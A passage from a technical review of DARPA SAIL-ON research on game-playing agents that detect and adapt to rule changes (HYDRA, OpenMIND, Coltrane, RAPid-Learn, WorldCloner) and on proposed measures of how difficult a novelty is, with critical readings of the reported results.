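| PolyCraft | Trees yield two to five times as many logs | The old plan wastes effort | Model corrected after one game, and score up by about half |

In the first CartPole test, the same planner without repair stayed at about 40%, so the repair accounted for the recovery. A deep Q-network fell to about 20% and recovered only to about 40% after 300 more episodes. The comparison with the network is less informative, because HYDRA's designers had given it the equations of motion and a short list of numbers that might be wrong, while the network had neither.

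The repairs are easy to interpret. For the heavier cart, HYDRA increased the cart's mass in its model by 9 and changed nothing else. For the doubled push, it estimated a force of 20 or 21; the true value was 20. For the quadrupled push, data from a single episode sometimes led to a wrong repair, which HYDRA corrected after more episodes.

The PolyCraft result shows an advantage of monitoring predictions instead of failures, since extra logs cause no failures. But monitoring predictions can also miss changes. When gravity in CartPole rose to 20, HYDRA attempted no repairs and its performance barely dropped. It used only its inconsistency score to detect novelty in CartPole, so it presumably would not have reported this change in a SAIL-ON trial.

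A second monitor in Angry Birds is a neural network that predicts the score of each shot. It separated novel shots from ordinary ones well when gravity stopped acting on the birds (an AUROC of 0.91), but it performed about as well as guessing on five of the nine novelties tested, including a storm and a new kind of block.

HYDRA can also adapt without changing its model. If it keeps failing, it moves the first task on its list to the end. In one altered Angry Birds level, hitting the lower pig first brought down a platform, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA stopped winning altogether when it couldn't reorder its tasks. Reordering let it shoot the pigs in the right order and win about half its games. It didn't win more because it often missed the harder shot.

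The main weakness of these experiments is that Mohan and colleagues chose public novelties that they expected HYDRA to handle. Each repair test in the table changed either a number that HYDRA could adjust or something that closely matched one. The tests show that the search works when HYDRA can make the needed repair, but not how often it could do so for a hidden novelty. In the 2021 Angry Birds competition, where the novelties were hidden, HYDRA came third of six on points. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023) applies the same design in a military simulator.

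### OpenMIND

OpenMIND, from Smart Information Flow Technologies, makes broader, less precise repairs. It reacts when its planner can't find a plan, when an action fails or when it meets an object or feature it doesn't recognize. It first forms general guesses about what has happened, which Musliner and colleagues call novelty hypotheses, and then derives narrower hypotheses that it can test by acting.

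For example, when OpenMIND first finds an axe in PolyCraft, it might guess that the new object is a useful tool for some action. A testable version is that breaking a tree costs less with the axe than without it. If the test succeeds, the planner prefers to use the axe from then on. OpenMIND can respond to surprises in several other ways:

- If it repeatedly fails to break a particular block, it stops including that block in its plans.
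- If a crafting recipe stops working, it tries rotating the recipe, in case the game now presents it differently.
- It adds a preliminary goal, such as making an axe, before pursuing the usual one.
- As a last resort against an obstacle, it removes whatever is new. It might break unfamiliar fence blocks and find that it can then reach its original goal.
- As a last resort against a change it can't perceive, it tries anything. If Angry Birds shows no pigs but the game hasn't ended, it shoots at any object.

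It also retries hypotheses that didn't help the first time. None of these rules refers to Minecraft or Angry Birds, so they can work in both. The planner, Metric-FF, was an existing program.

Musliner and colleagues call the results of the month 12 and month 18 evaluations "generally improving". They conclude that very general, "knowledge-poor" strategies are feasible and effective without explanatory hypotheses or models. This is a little surprising because the team's central idea was reasoning about hypotheses, but OpenMIND can learn that breaking the fence helps without knowing why the fence is there. The team also suggests that some random behavior would get an agent past certain obstacles even if it never detected or understood them.

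The fence and axe examples are evidence that such strategies are feasible, but there is less evidence that they are effective. In the 2021 Angry Birds competition, OpenMIND won the detection award but came fifth of six on points, though its low rank might be partly due to weak play even without novelty.

OpenMIND also could not yet revise its model of what an action produces. Musliner and colleagues listed this as future work, giving the example of a block that yields more than one log. HYDRA corrected its model for this change after one game. OpenMIND could presumably still find the extra logs in its inventory and replan, but it couldn't count on them in its first plan.

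### Coltrane

Coltrane, from Charles River Analytics, searches a much larger set of repairs. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues presented an early version in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, a 2022 symposium paper. They wrote its knowledge as probabilistic programs, which include random choices and can be used to calculate how likely an observation is.

Coltrane's model of a die has several layers. The lowest holds individual rolls, and the next holds the distribution that produces them, which is initially uniform over 1 to 6. The third holds the type of die, and the top layer holds a program for generating other types. Coltrane keeps a few specific hypotheses at each layer and allows that all of them may be wrong. It detects novelty when none of them explains the data. A roll of 8 immediately rules out a six-sided die. A loaded die takes longer to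 discover, because Coltrane needs enough rolls for a statistical test to reject the uniform distribution.

Coltrane then creates new hypotheses by making small changes to the old ones, a method called probabilistic program synthesis. Suppose the price of Boardwalk doubles. The change might affect Boardwalk alone, its color group, its side of the board or every property. It might cover only the purchase price or extend to rents and mortgages. Coltrane creates a hypothesis for each combination and discards those that later observations contradict. If Park Place still has its usual price, Coltrane can drop every hypothesis in which the purchase price of the whole color group has doubled. Changes to the layout of the board have so many possible explanations that Coltrane sometimes keeps thousands of hypotheses at once.

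Coltrane chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. The search repeatedly selects a promising position, adds a possible move, plays the game forward from there with a simple strategy, and updates its estimates for the moves along that path. Monopoly games are long, so Coltrane stops each simulation after 100 game actions and estimates the rest from a precomputed table of expected cash flow. It recalculates the table when a rule changes. Its rules of thumb, such as which color groups are worth buying, use the same prices and rents as its model, so they change when the model does.

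To separate the effect of adaptation from general skill at the game, the team had Coltrane play 100 games with each of 11 known novelties with its novelty detection on, and another 100 with each with detection off. Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 of 1,100 with it off, a statistically significant difference.

About 70% of the gain came from two novelties. Detection raised wins from 43 to 64 when the red properties cost a quarter as much and earned ten times the rent, and from 39 to 61 when Boardwalk stretched over ten spaces. Across the other nine novelties, Coltrane won 420 games with detection on and 402 with it off, a difference that could easily be chance. Adaptation helped when the change created a large opportunity, but otherwise made little measurable difference. This makes sense because many of the other changes, such as swapping Boardwalk and Park Place,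 barely affect how a player should play.

An independent evaluator then ran about 120 trials with hidden novelties, each consisting of 20 Monopoly games. Coltrane reported novelty in 66% of the novel games. When it detected a change, it usually did so within one game. It won 50% of games before the changes and 52% after them, with a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points on the later figure. Coltrane kept playing well, but these trials included no runs with detection turned off for comparison, so they don't show how much its repairs contributed.

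PolyCraft was harder for Coltrane. In the team's own tests, it detected all eight novelties perfectly but scored zero on two of them. In one, fences surrounded the trees and Coltrane could not find a way through. The other was a harmless change to the material of the outer walls, which seems to have given Coltrane so many new objects to form hypotheses about that its planner ran out of time. In the independent test, Coltrane detected 64% of hidden novelties and made the pogo stick in only 34% of novel games.

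The abstract of *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that makes small changes to programs in a traditional programming language. According to the abstract, Coltrane recovered its pre-novelty performance, and sometimes exceeded it, in a formal external evaluation and in the team's own demonstrations. The early Monopoly results are consistent with that claim, but the early PolyCraft results are not.

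### The 2021 Monopoly solver

The Monopoly agent from Arizona State and Tufts has a simpler way of adapting. It doesn't search for explanations. Instead, it calculates the value of a position from the game's current prices, rents and layout, and updates those figures whenever they change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give the value of a position $s$ as

$$V(s) = M_{\text{assets}} + R_s + R_l + M_{\text{monopoly}}$$

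The first term is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. $R_s$ is the rent it expects to collect over the next five turns minus the rent it expects to pay, and $R_l$ is a similar figure for five laps of the board. The last term estimates what the agent's most promising color group could earn once complete and developed. The agent halves this estimate for each property it still lacks, so a group missing two properties counts for a quarter of its potential.

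On each turn, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It compares the game's current values with the expected ones, treats any difference as novelty and updates the formula.
2. It infers values that it can't read directly. It estimates the odds of each die from past rolls, for example, and learns a changed sale price by selling something.
3. It rules out moves that would leave it at risk of bankruptcy.
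4. It simulates each remaining move one step ahead and picks the one that leads to the most valuable position.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had their agent look only one step ahead because dice, cards and opponents can upset any longer plan. They decided against training a large neural network to evaluate positions, since they didn't know what changes the agent would face. An independent evaluator tested the agent over trials of 100 games and compared it with the best competing agent.

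| Novelty | Detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
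| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The solver won more games than its competitor on eight of the nine kinds of novelty, though it was also ahead without novelty. The competitor's figures may contain a copying error, since its win rate is exactly 58.448% for both easy class and easy representation novelties.

The solver detected hard representation novelties in only 32% of trials but won 82% of its games, more than it won without novelty. It may have read the new board correctly without reporting a change, so its formula stayed accurate. Alternatively, the changes may have made the game easier for strong players, since the best competitor also won slightly more often than usual. The evaluator did not run the solver with its updates turned off, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

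Hard class novelties had the opposite result. The solver detected them in 48% of trials, its best rate for any class novelty, but won only 29% of its games, when an equal share among four players would be 25%. It kept 38% of its ordinary win rate, whereas the competitor kept 68%, assuming the same team had the best result in both rows. This may be because the solver can put a changed rent into its formula, but a new kind of property or action might affect the game in a way that none of the four terms covers.

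### Changes the model cannot describe

The solver's result on hard class novelties fits a general objection to model repair, that an agent can fix an error only if its model can represent the correct answer. HYDRA can discover that gravity is 20 because its model contains a number for gravity. It could not discover a new magnetic force between blocks if its designers had not included such a force in the model. It might instead find a wrong value for something else, which might explain one shot but not the next.

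Coltrane's scores are consistent with the objection. Its team chose the known Monopoly novelties to cover what Coltrane could detect and reason about, and Coltrane detected eight of the 11 well or perfectly. But it reported novelty in only 66% of games with hidden novelties. In PolyCraft, detection fell from 100% for known novelties to 64% for hidden ones. Some hidden changes may have been subtler, so missing vocabulary may not explain the whole gap.

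Mohan and colleagues largely accept the objection. They acknowledge that HYDRA depends on a hand-picked list of adjustable numbers, and plan to let it add or remove conditions, effects and whole processes. They also say that no repair method can guarantee success in general, because a novelty can have arbitrary effects. Musliner and colleagues instead answer that an agent often doesn't need to describe the change. For example, OpenMIND can break a fence without modeling how fences work. This approach works for obstacles, but it helps little with a change such as stronger gravity, which requires the agent to calculate a new shot.

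Loyall and colleagues give the most ambitious reply. Programs can express an unlimited number of changes, and Coltrane makes searching them feasible by assuming that a novelty is usually a small modification of a familiar domain. This is reasonable for SAIL-ON, where the domain teams made novelties by editing a working game. It is less certain outside a game, and a small change to the simulator's code may require a large change to the agent's model. Even in Monopoly, the 2022 version of Coltrane handled only dice with whole numbers on their faces, although its designers had described a die that sends the player to Boardwalk.

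A richer vocabulary also makes the search harder. According to *PoE-World* (2025), world models written as computer programs need less data than neural networks. But earlier systems of this kind struggled beyond simple gridworlds because they searched for one large program that described everything. *PoE-World* instead builds its model from smaller parts. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong and colleagues (2025) propose building a model for each situation from the variables relevant to it. Such an agent would not be limited to a fixed list of variables, but it would still have to work out which ones matter.

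The objection is weaker if the agent only needs to perform well. Holder and colleagues say that characterizing a novelty can help an agent choose how to adapt, but they don't say the characterization must be correct. In CartPole, for example, halving the cart's mass has much the same effect on its motion as doubling the force of each push. An agent that mistakes one change for the other could still balance the pole, but it would lose credit for characterization, and its model could fail if a later change affected mass and force differently.

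## Agents that combine planning with learning by trial

An agent that cannot describe a change may still overcome it by trying different actions until one works. Researchers at Tufts University and the Georgia Institute of Technology built SAIL-ON agents on this idea. The agents use explicit knowledge for whatever has stayed the same and reinforcement learning for what has changed.

### Why neither method was enough alone

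Holder and colleagues consider reinforcement learning impractical on its own where no large-scale simulation is available, because it needs so much experience. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) add in *RAPid-Learn* that methods for changing environments usually assume gradual change. An abrupt change can cause catastrophic forgetting and force the agent to relearn the whole task.

The Tufts team found the pogo-stick task hard for reinforcement learning even without a novelty. Agents rewarded only for finishing the pogo stick made no useful progress. When the team also rewarded intermediate actions such as approaching a tree, the agent learned to keep turning away from a tree and approaching it again until the game ended. The team fixed this by rewarding an action only when the agent needed it next. One network then learned the task in about 247,000 steps and another in 1.48 million, and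 both succeeded about 95% of the time after training.

A planner with a handwritten model completed the same task every time. But a planner can only combine the operators, or action descriptions, in its model. Suppose ordinary trees stop giving rubber, and the agent must place its tap near a new kind of tree. If the model has no operator for placing a tap, the planner cannot produce a plan that includes that action, however long it searches. It will keep returning the old plan, which fails at the same step each time.

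The Tufts group's 2021 agent (Muhammad and colleagues) used reasoning to deal with novelty, including when it had to use the new thing to finish its task. Goel and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, count it among the systems that revise their operators' preconditions and effects. They argue that such systems can handle a novelty only if its workings follow from what the agent already knows. They developed RAPid-Learn to try to remove this limit.

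### Learning only the failed step

RAPid-Learn pairs each operator with an executor, the behavior that carries it out. The operator for extracting rubber describes the result, which is one more piece of rubber in the inventory. The executor specifies where the behavior can start, which moves to make and when to stop. If an operator fails, the agent learns a new executor for it and keeps the rest of the plan unchanged.

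The hardest of the team's novelties is the rubber tree described above, which they tested in a 12-by-12 version of NovelGridworlds. The agent deals with it as follows:

1. It computes a plan with its old model and carries it out until it has crafted a tree tap.
2. It tries to extract rubber from an ordinary tree. No rubber appears in its inventory, so the operator's expected effect is missing and the agent registers an impasse.
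3. It checks whether it already has an executor for this failure. It doesn't, so it starts reinforcement learning on this step.
4. It lists the situations that would get it past the impasse. Having the rubber is one. The results of later steps in the plan also count, as long as the planner can find a route from there to the goal.
5. It practices over many episodes. In each one, it follows the old plan up to the failed step and then has up to 300 steps to reach a listed situation.
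6. Once it succeeds reliably, it stores the new executor and returns to the plan.

The agent learns an executor in which it stands one block from the rubber tree, places the tap, moves in front of the tap and extracts the rubber. The planning model cannot represent "one block away", but the executor does not need it to. The agent then reaches a second impasse, because the next step of its plan is to break the tree in front of it and rubber trees are unbreakable. It learns another executor for that step.

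The planner also decides the rewards during practice:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1000 & \text{if the agent reaches a listed situation and a plan to the goal exists} \\ -350 & \text{if it reaches one but no such plan exists} \\ -1 & \text{for any other step} \end{cases}$$

The penalty of 350 discourages irreversible mistakes, such as crafting so many sticks that too little wood remains for the pogo stick.

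The agent can skip a step that has become impossible, because the results of later steps count as success. In the "scrape-plank" novelty, breaking a tree no longer yields a log, but a new action scrapes four planks directly from the tree. The old plan used logs only to make planks, so the agent can scrape the planks and continue the plan from there.

RAPid-Learn can also guide its exploration, on the assumption that whatever is new is the reason the agent is stuck. The planner sometimes walks the agent to a new object before practice begins. The agent also favors new actions and the operator that failed. One version does this by adjusting the learned preference for each action $a$:

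$$\text{preference}(a) \pm c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$. The sign is plus for the favored actions and minus for the others, so a favored action gets the largest boost when the agent has rarely tried it. A second version raises the chance of every favored action equally. A third explores at random, without this guidance.

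### What the step counts show

The team compared the three versions with two transfer-learning agents that had already learned the ordinary task. The table gives the number of steps to adapt, averaged over ten runs, with the success rate afterward in parentheses.

| Novelty | Random exploration | Equal boost | Boost for rarely tried actions | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
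| Rubber comes only from a tap placed at a rubber tree | 37,300 (91%) | 32,800 (93%) | 28,500 (95%) | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire; axe and water supplied | 6,930 (98%) | 4,560 (97%) | 4,020 (97%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 1,490 (84%) | 1,300 (85%) | 2,350 (95%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
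| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 5,120 (98%) | 4,400 (99%) | 8,610 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| Trees give planks by scraping instead of logs | 1,720 (96%) | 2,010 (87%) | 6,820 (86%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

Policy reuse is the closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and settings as RAPid-Learn. On the four novelties where policy reuse converged, it needed 112 to 374 times as many steps as RAPid-Learn with random exploration. The actor-critic agent, which used a different algorithm, needed 25 to 66 times as many.

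These ratios mostly measure the value of a handwritten model that is still largely correct. Goel and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that RAPid-Learn's full description of the environment "heavily biases any comparison in its favor". RAPid-Learn's learner had to discover a few actions, while the transfer agents had to adapt behavior that covered the whole task. Their earlier training did help, since in the cases where they converged, they needed 13% to 71% of the steps they had taken to learn the ordinary task.

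The guided exploration contributed much less. Random exploration was the fastest version on scrape-plank and came second on the single axe and fire novelties. It had the worst average on the rubber tree, but results there varied so much between runs that its gap from the best version is smaller than the standard error. Guided exploration may have helped so little because the team set $c$ to 0.0005. At step 300, an action tried only once gets a boost of about 0.001, which matters only if two actions are almost tied.

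The planner's movement shortcuts mattered more. In the main experiment, the learner could choose an action such as "approach the water", and a route-finding algorithm would move the agent there. When the team removed these shortcuts, the randomly exploring version failed to learn the fire novelty in which it had to find the water.

Adapting quickly also didn't guarantee good performance afterward. When the agent had to find the axe, the version that adapted fastest succeeded in 85% of later games, fewer than either transfer agent. Goel and colleagues write that both guided versions reached 96% on the three novelties that broke a single step, but their table shows rates from 85% to 99%, averaging about 92%.

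Even the smallest step counts involve many games. The team counted an agent as adapted only after it succeeded in 96 of 100 episodes, and every episode began from the start of the task, so an agent would need about as many games as a whole SAIL-ON series in PolyCraft. That number overstates how long an agent takes to become useful, though. The fastest result, 1,300 steps, averages no more than about 14 steps per episode, so the agent must have been succeeding from early on.

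### Practicing in an imagined world

Georgia Tech's agent, WorldCloner, does some of this practice inside a model of the world. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* describes it as a neuro-symbolic system, in which a neural network chooses the actions and explicit rules predict their results. WorldCloner learns these rules from experience, whereas RAPid-Learn's designers wrote its planning model by hand.

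In one NovGrid maze, a yellow key opens the door until the blue key replaces it. WorldCloner would have a learned rule that using the yellow key opens the door. When the door stays shut, the observation contradicts the rule, and the agent can correct that rule without changing the others. It then uses the corrected rules to simulate more games and trains its network on them, which takes computing time but no real games. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent that Balloch and colleagues tested on this change needed about 300,000 more steps in the maze itself.

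The approach relies on most of the rules staying the same after the change. Balloch and colleagues state this assumption when they distinguish novelty from transfer learning. In transfer learning, the new task can be completely unrelated to the old one, while in their account of novelty, a "usually realistic" transformation connects the two worlds.

Imagined practice is only as good as the rules it uses. The first failure at the door shows that the yellow key no longer works, but not that the blue one does, so the agent still has to try the blue key in the real maze. Another NovGrid novelty makes lava harmless. Because lava previously ended the game at once, a trained agent avoids it and never learns that the rule has changed. Practicing with the old rule would strengthen that avoidance. A third novelty makes actions unreliable, so the agent can't tell from one unexpected result whether a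 rule has changed or the result was due to chance.

Georgia Tech researchers tested WorldCloner in NovGrid, which they had designed themselves. The experiments can show whether explicit rules speed up learning in NovGrid's mazes, but DARPA had complained about this kind of self-made test.

### Turning a learned behavior into an operator

RAPid-Learn doesn't pass what it learns back to its planner. In later games its plans still include extracting rubber from an ordinary tree, and the agent runs its new executor only after that step has failed. The agent can still finish a pogo stick this way, but the planner can't include the new behavior when it compares plans or use it as a step toward a different goal.

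To fix this, the agent would have to add to its model an operator that specifies when the behavior works and what it achieves. Goel and colleagues were working on this and called it non-trivial when the behavior is encoded in a neural network. The network's weights produce the right moves but contain no explicit description of the conditions under which those moves succeed.

An earlier Tufts method, SPOTTER (2021), created new operators through reinforcement learning. According to Goel and colleagues, it needed a custom planner and the same starting layout every time, and it did not work with neural networks. RAPid-Learn removed those restrictions but did not create new operators.

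*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) tries to provide both by discovering operators and learning a policy to carry out each one. Its agent learns a model of its environment and gets an internal reward for exploring what is unfamiliar. It also uses reward machines, which divide a task into stages and reward the agent for moving from one stage to the next. The researchers tested the agent on pick-and-place tasks and report that it adapted to the novelties with less experience than traditional methods and the best existing hybrids.

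If the newer method is better, the improvement more likely comes from the learned model, the reward machines or the operators than from curiosity alone. In NovelGym, a curiosity module had made the hybrid agents slightly slower. The researchers leave more complex real-world tasks to future work.

### Known novelties and outside evaluators

The Tufts laboratory designed RAPid-Learn, the gridworld and the five test scenarios, and set up the competing agents. All five scenarios suit the method. Each one makes a step of the plan fail, which Goel and colleagues say is the only kind of novelty the method handles. The environment is fully observable and deterministic, and the goal stays fixed. In every scenario, something new also provides the way around the problem, so the agent can safely assume that new things deserve attention. A scenario that also included a useless new object would test that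 assumption, but none of the five does.

Results from similar hybrids in NovelGym suggest that the advantage depends on the set-up. When agents needed an axe to break trees, the plain transfer agent took just 1.7 times as many steps as the plain hybrid. When the crafting table was on fire, the transfer agent was faster than the hybrid, whereas RAPid-Learn had been far faster than both of its competitors on a similar fire. The minimum adaptation time in NovelGym's measure probably narrowed the gap in the axe test, but it can't explain why the transfer agent was faster in the fire test. The hybrid design therefore doesn't guarantee faster learning, even on changes that its builders know about.

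The 2024 architecture by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues combines reasoning, exploration and reinforcement learning in one agent. The agent treats a violated expectation in its plan as a sign of novelty. It then chooses a response using exploration and counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would follow if some fact were different. If it lacks an action that would get around the change, it uses reinforcement learning.

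PolyCraft's fences show why this order makes sense. When a fence blocks an agent's path to a tree, the agent can reason that its old plan would work if the fence were gone, and test whether an action it already has will remove it. If one does, the agent can return to planning after a few moves. It needs to learn a new action only if every known one fails, and that could take a hundred games or more.

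This architecture had a more independent evaluation than RAPid-Learn. According to Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas evaluated it. They came from the program's testing side and had not developed the agent, but they co-authored the paper and so had a stake in the results.

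## Attempts to predict how hard a change will be

SAIL-ON's agents often recovered from one change and failed on another that looked no harder. DARPA had asked in its solicitation for quantitative measures of novelty that would match how difficult a change is for an AI system. Without such measures, agents that have faced different changes are hard to compare. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving systems, one that can cope with oil on the road and one that can cope with snow. Judging which system is better requires knowing whether oil or snow is harder to handle.

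The program's teams labeled novelties easy, medium or hard. Doctor and colleagues wrote that the labels referred to both detecting and accommodating a novelty, but *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* limits them to accommodation. The narrower meaning is safer because a change can be easy to detect but hard to accommodate. In the CartPole3D test, for example, the agent detected the "hard" attacks by balls sooner than the "easy" ones but scored worse on them.

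### How much an agent must rewrite

In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, Alspector (2021) proposed measuring difficulty by how much an agent has to change what it knows. He compares the agent's skill program before and after the agent learns to handle the novelty. A skill program is the agent's knowledge and abilities for a task at a given moment. It has a representation, such as a set of rules or a network's weights, and a procedure that uses the representation to make predictions. The procedure stays about the same size, so Alspector counts only edits to the representation.

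The exact version of the measure comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In simplified notation, it is

$$GD = \frac{K(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}{K(\text{new})}$$

Here $K(\text{new})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the new skill program from nothing, and $K(\text{new} \mid \text{old})$ is the length of the shortest one that produces it from the old skill program. A value of 0 means the agent has nothing to learn, and a value of 1 means its old knowledge doesn't help. Representation edit distance (RED) is Alspector's practical approximation of this measure.

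Suppose an agent predicts $y$ from $x$ with the curve $y = 3x^2 + 7x + 2$, which is one of Alspector's examples, and that each of the three coefficients takes 8 bits to store. If the novelty changes the 2 to a 5, the agent rewrites 8 of its 24 bits, so RED is 8/24, or 0.33. If the novelty instead adds a term in $x^3$, the agent keeps its old coefficients and adds one, so RED is 8/32, or 0.25. (This leaves out the few bits needed to specify where the edit goes.)

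Real skill programs are harder to measure, and researchers would have to approximate several things:

- **The shortest program.** No algorithm can find it in general, so Alspector suggests using a compression program such as gzip. If the old skill program compresses to 100 bytes, the new one to 110 and the two joined together to 125, the distance is (125 − 100)/110, or 0.23.
- **The best representation.** Researchers would have to settle for one that is small and accurate enough.
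- **Distances between concepts.** For knowledge in the form of linked facts, Alspector suggests counting the web pages that mention each term or both. These distances can behave oddly. "Fried" is close to "chicken" and "chicken" is close to "feather", but "fried" may be far from "feather".
- **The edit.** Alspector says it may be enough to subtract the old compressed length from the new one. But this would give zero when a 2 becomes a 5, because both curves take 24 bits.

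Alspector then divides RED by the sum of the agent's relevant prior knowledge and its experience, so the same edit counts as harder for an agent with less of either. His practical formula for prior knowledge seems to contain a mistake. An agent that already has 80 of the 100 bits it needs should score 0.8 by his exact definition, but the practical formula gives 0.2.

A more basic limitation is that no one can calculate RED without already knowing the new skill program. Evaluators could meet this requirement in a simulator because they know every novelty in it, and Alspector expects that a developer could write a program to handle them all. Even then, RED measures the size of the correction, not the work of finding it. HYDRA, for example, corrected the mass of a heavier cart much faster when it could adjust only one number in its model, though the final edit was the same size. Alspector reported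 no experiments and called for tests of his predictions.

### The complexity of a domain

Doctor and colleagues started from the environment instead of the agent's knowledge. They defined complexity as the space of possibilities in a domain, and difficulty as the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. They hoped that measuring complexity would help predict difficulty.

The main example is an underwater vehicle whose planning software worked in a simulator. In the open sea, the vehicle's sensors produced many different readings for what was effectively the same situation. The software treated each difference as a discrepancy and could get stuck replanning. The vehicle could do almost nothing useful until engineers simplified the sensor data.

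The framework divides complexity into intrinsic complexity, which exists regardless of the agent, and extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent's skills. Researchers estimate both using three kinds of measures.

| Measure | Intrinsic question | Extrinsic question |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | How big is the problem space? | How long a sequence of decisions does success require? |
| Sparsity | How thinly is the information spread? | What proportion of attempts succeed? |
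| Diversity | How hard is the information to summarize? | How hard is it to tell good choices from bad ones? |

Intrinsic complexity covers both the task and its environment. A busy street contains far more than a chessboard, but driving one meter forward is easier than beating a strong chess player. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but it can make the task simpler by blocking a wrong path.

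*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* applies these measures to several SAIL-ON testbeds. The table compares ordinary two-dimensional CartPole with PolyCraft's pogo-stick task. State-space complexity is the base-10 logarithm of the number of possible states, and game-tree complexity is the logarithm of the number of ways a game can unfold.

| Measure | CartPole | Pogo-stick task |
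|---|---|---|
| State-space complexity | 6 | 60.1 |
| Possible actions at each step | 2 | 43 |
| Average game length in steps | 50 | 500 |
| Game-tree complexity | 30 | 816.7 |
| Sparsity (share of action sequences that succeed) | 0.117 | Below 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Diversity (entropy) | 20.6 for sensor readings | 0.87 for the task description |

The sparsity figure for the pogo-stick task comes from a much simpler problem, in which the agent walks 12 steps to a tree and breaks it. There are 792 correct orders for the steps and 43¹³ possible sequences of 13 actions. The figure describes the chances of an agent that acts at random, whereas a planner with an accurate model would calculate a route to the tree.

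PolyCraft is clearly the larger domain, but the exact figures are less comparable than they look. The researchers calculated game-tree complexity from the maximum game length for CartPole (100 steps) but the average length for PolyCraft (500). Using the average for both would reduce CartPole's figure from 30 to 15. CartPole's state count also depends on how finely the track is divided, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of 100 cart positions is somewhat arbitrary.

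Diversity has the most serious problem, because its values can't be used to rank CartPole, PolyCraft and Monopoly. The researchers calculated the entropy of something different in each game. In CartPole, diversity measures how varied the sensor readings are, and in PolyCraft, how evenly the task's description is spread over its elements. In Monopoly, it measures how uncertain the winner is, so it falls from 1.0 for four evenly matched players to 0.52 if one has an 80% chance of winning.

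The CartPole study also raised gravity from 9.8 to 250. This should have been a good test of the framework, because the same change had roughly halved the average performance of deep Q-networks in earlier experiments. Dimensionality stayed the same, since the counts of states and actions don't depend on gravity. Sparsity fell only from 0.117 to 0.112. The entropy of the sensor readings fell from 20.6 to 17.6, which would suggest a slightly simpler domain. The measures distinguish a small domain from a large one, but they gave little sign of a change that had roughly halved performance.

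Doctor and colleagues also describe a measure that does change with gravity. It is the number of layers in the smallest deep Q-network that can reach a given score when trained under one gravity and tested under another. Stronger gravity generally required more layers, and weaker gravity made less difference. But researchers have to run the networks in the changed world to get this number, so it measures difficulty after the fact. It also applies only to deep Q-networks. HYDRA, a different kind of agent, performed almost as well when gravity rose to 20.

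### Comparing solutions before and after

Nikonova and colleagues, from the laboratory that built the Angry Birds testbed, made a direct attempt at prediction. They reasoned that a novelty is harder if it removes solutions to a level or moves them further from the old ones. To estimate this, they had 50 random agents play for 100 episodes with and without the novelty, and they collected every sequence of shots that solved a level. In slightly simplified form, the distance between the two sets of solutions is

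$$D = \frac{(|A| - |B|) + \sum d}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Here $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of solutions found before and after the novelty. Each $d$, between 0 and 1, is the distance from one solution to the nearest solution with the same number of shots in the other set. If a novelty reduces 20 solutions to 8, and these differ from their nearest old solutions by 0.25 on average, then $D$ is (12 + 2)/20, or 0.7. If it creates enough new solutions, $D$ is negative. (The published formula divides by the larger set a second time, which would usually make $D$ far smaller than the values in the paper.)

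They calculated $D$ for 12 novelties, using 100 levels for each. They labeled a novelty easy if $D$ was 0 or less, medium if it was at most 0.3 and hard if it was higher. They then ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty.

| Predicted difficulty | Range of D | Change in pass rate for each novelty (%) | Average pass rate with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.16 to −0.03 | +20, −5, −7, −13 | 39.5% |
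| Medium | 0.22 to 0.29 | −2, −7, −9, −17, −19 | 38.7% |
| Hard | 0.43 to 0.76 | −10, −13, −35 | 22.1% |

Nikonova and colleagues conclude that their method predicted difficulty "with high accuracy". The average drops in pass rate do follow the predicted order, but those for easy and medium novelties are almost equal, and the predictions were less accurate for individual novelties. One hard novelty lowered the pass rate by 10%, while one easy novelty lowered it by 13%. Two medium novelties lowered it more than two of the three hard ones did.

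Most of the correlation between $D$ and the change in pass rate comes from two extreme cases. The correlation is about −0.70 across all 12 novelties, but only −0.26 without the two that changed the pass rate by +20% and −35%. With ten data points, that is weak evidence of a relationship.

Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge that one easy and one medium novelty should have swapped labels. They suspect that the errors came from random variation among the sampling agents or the small number of levels, and they expect more sampling to help. More sampling would not remove another likely cause: random sampling gives every solution equal weight, while a skilled agent uses only a few kinds of shot. A novelty could remove most of a level's solutions but leave the shot that agent uses most, or remove only that shot.

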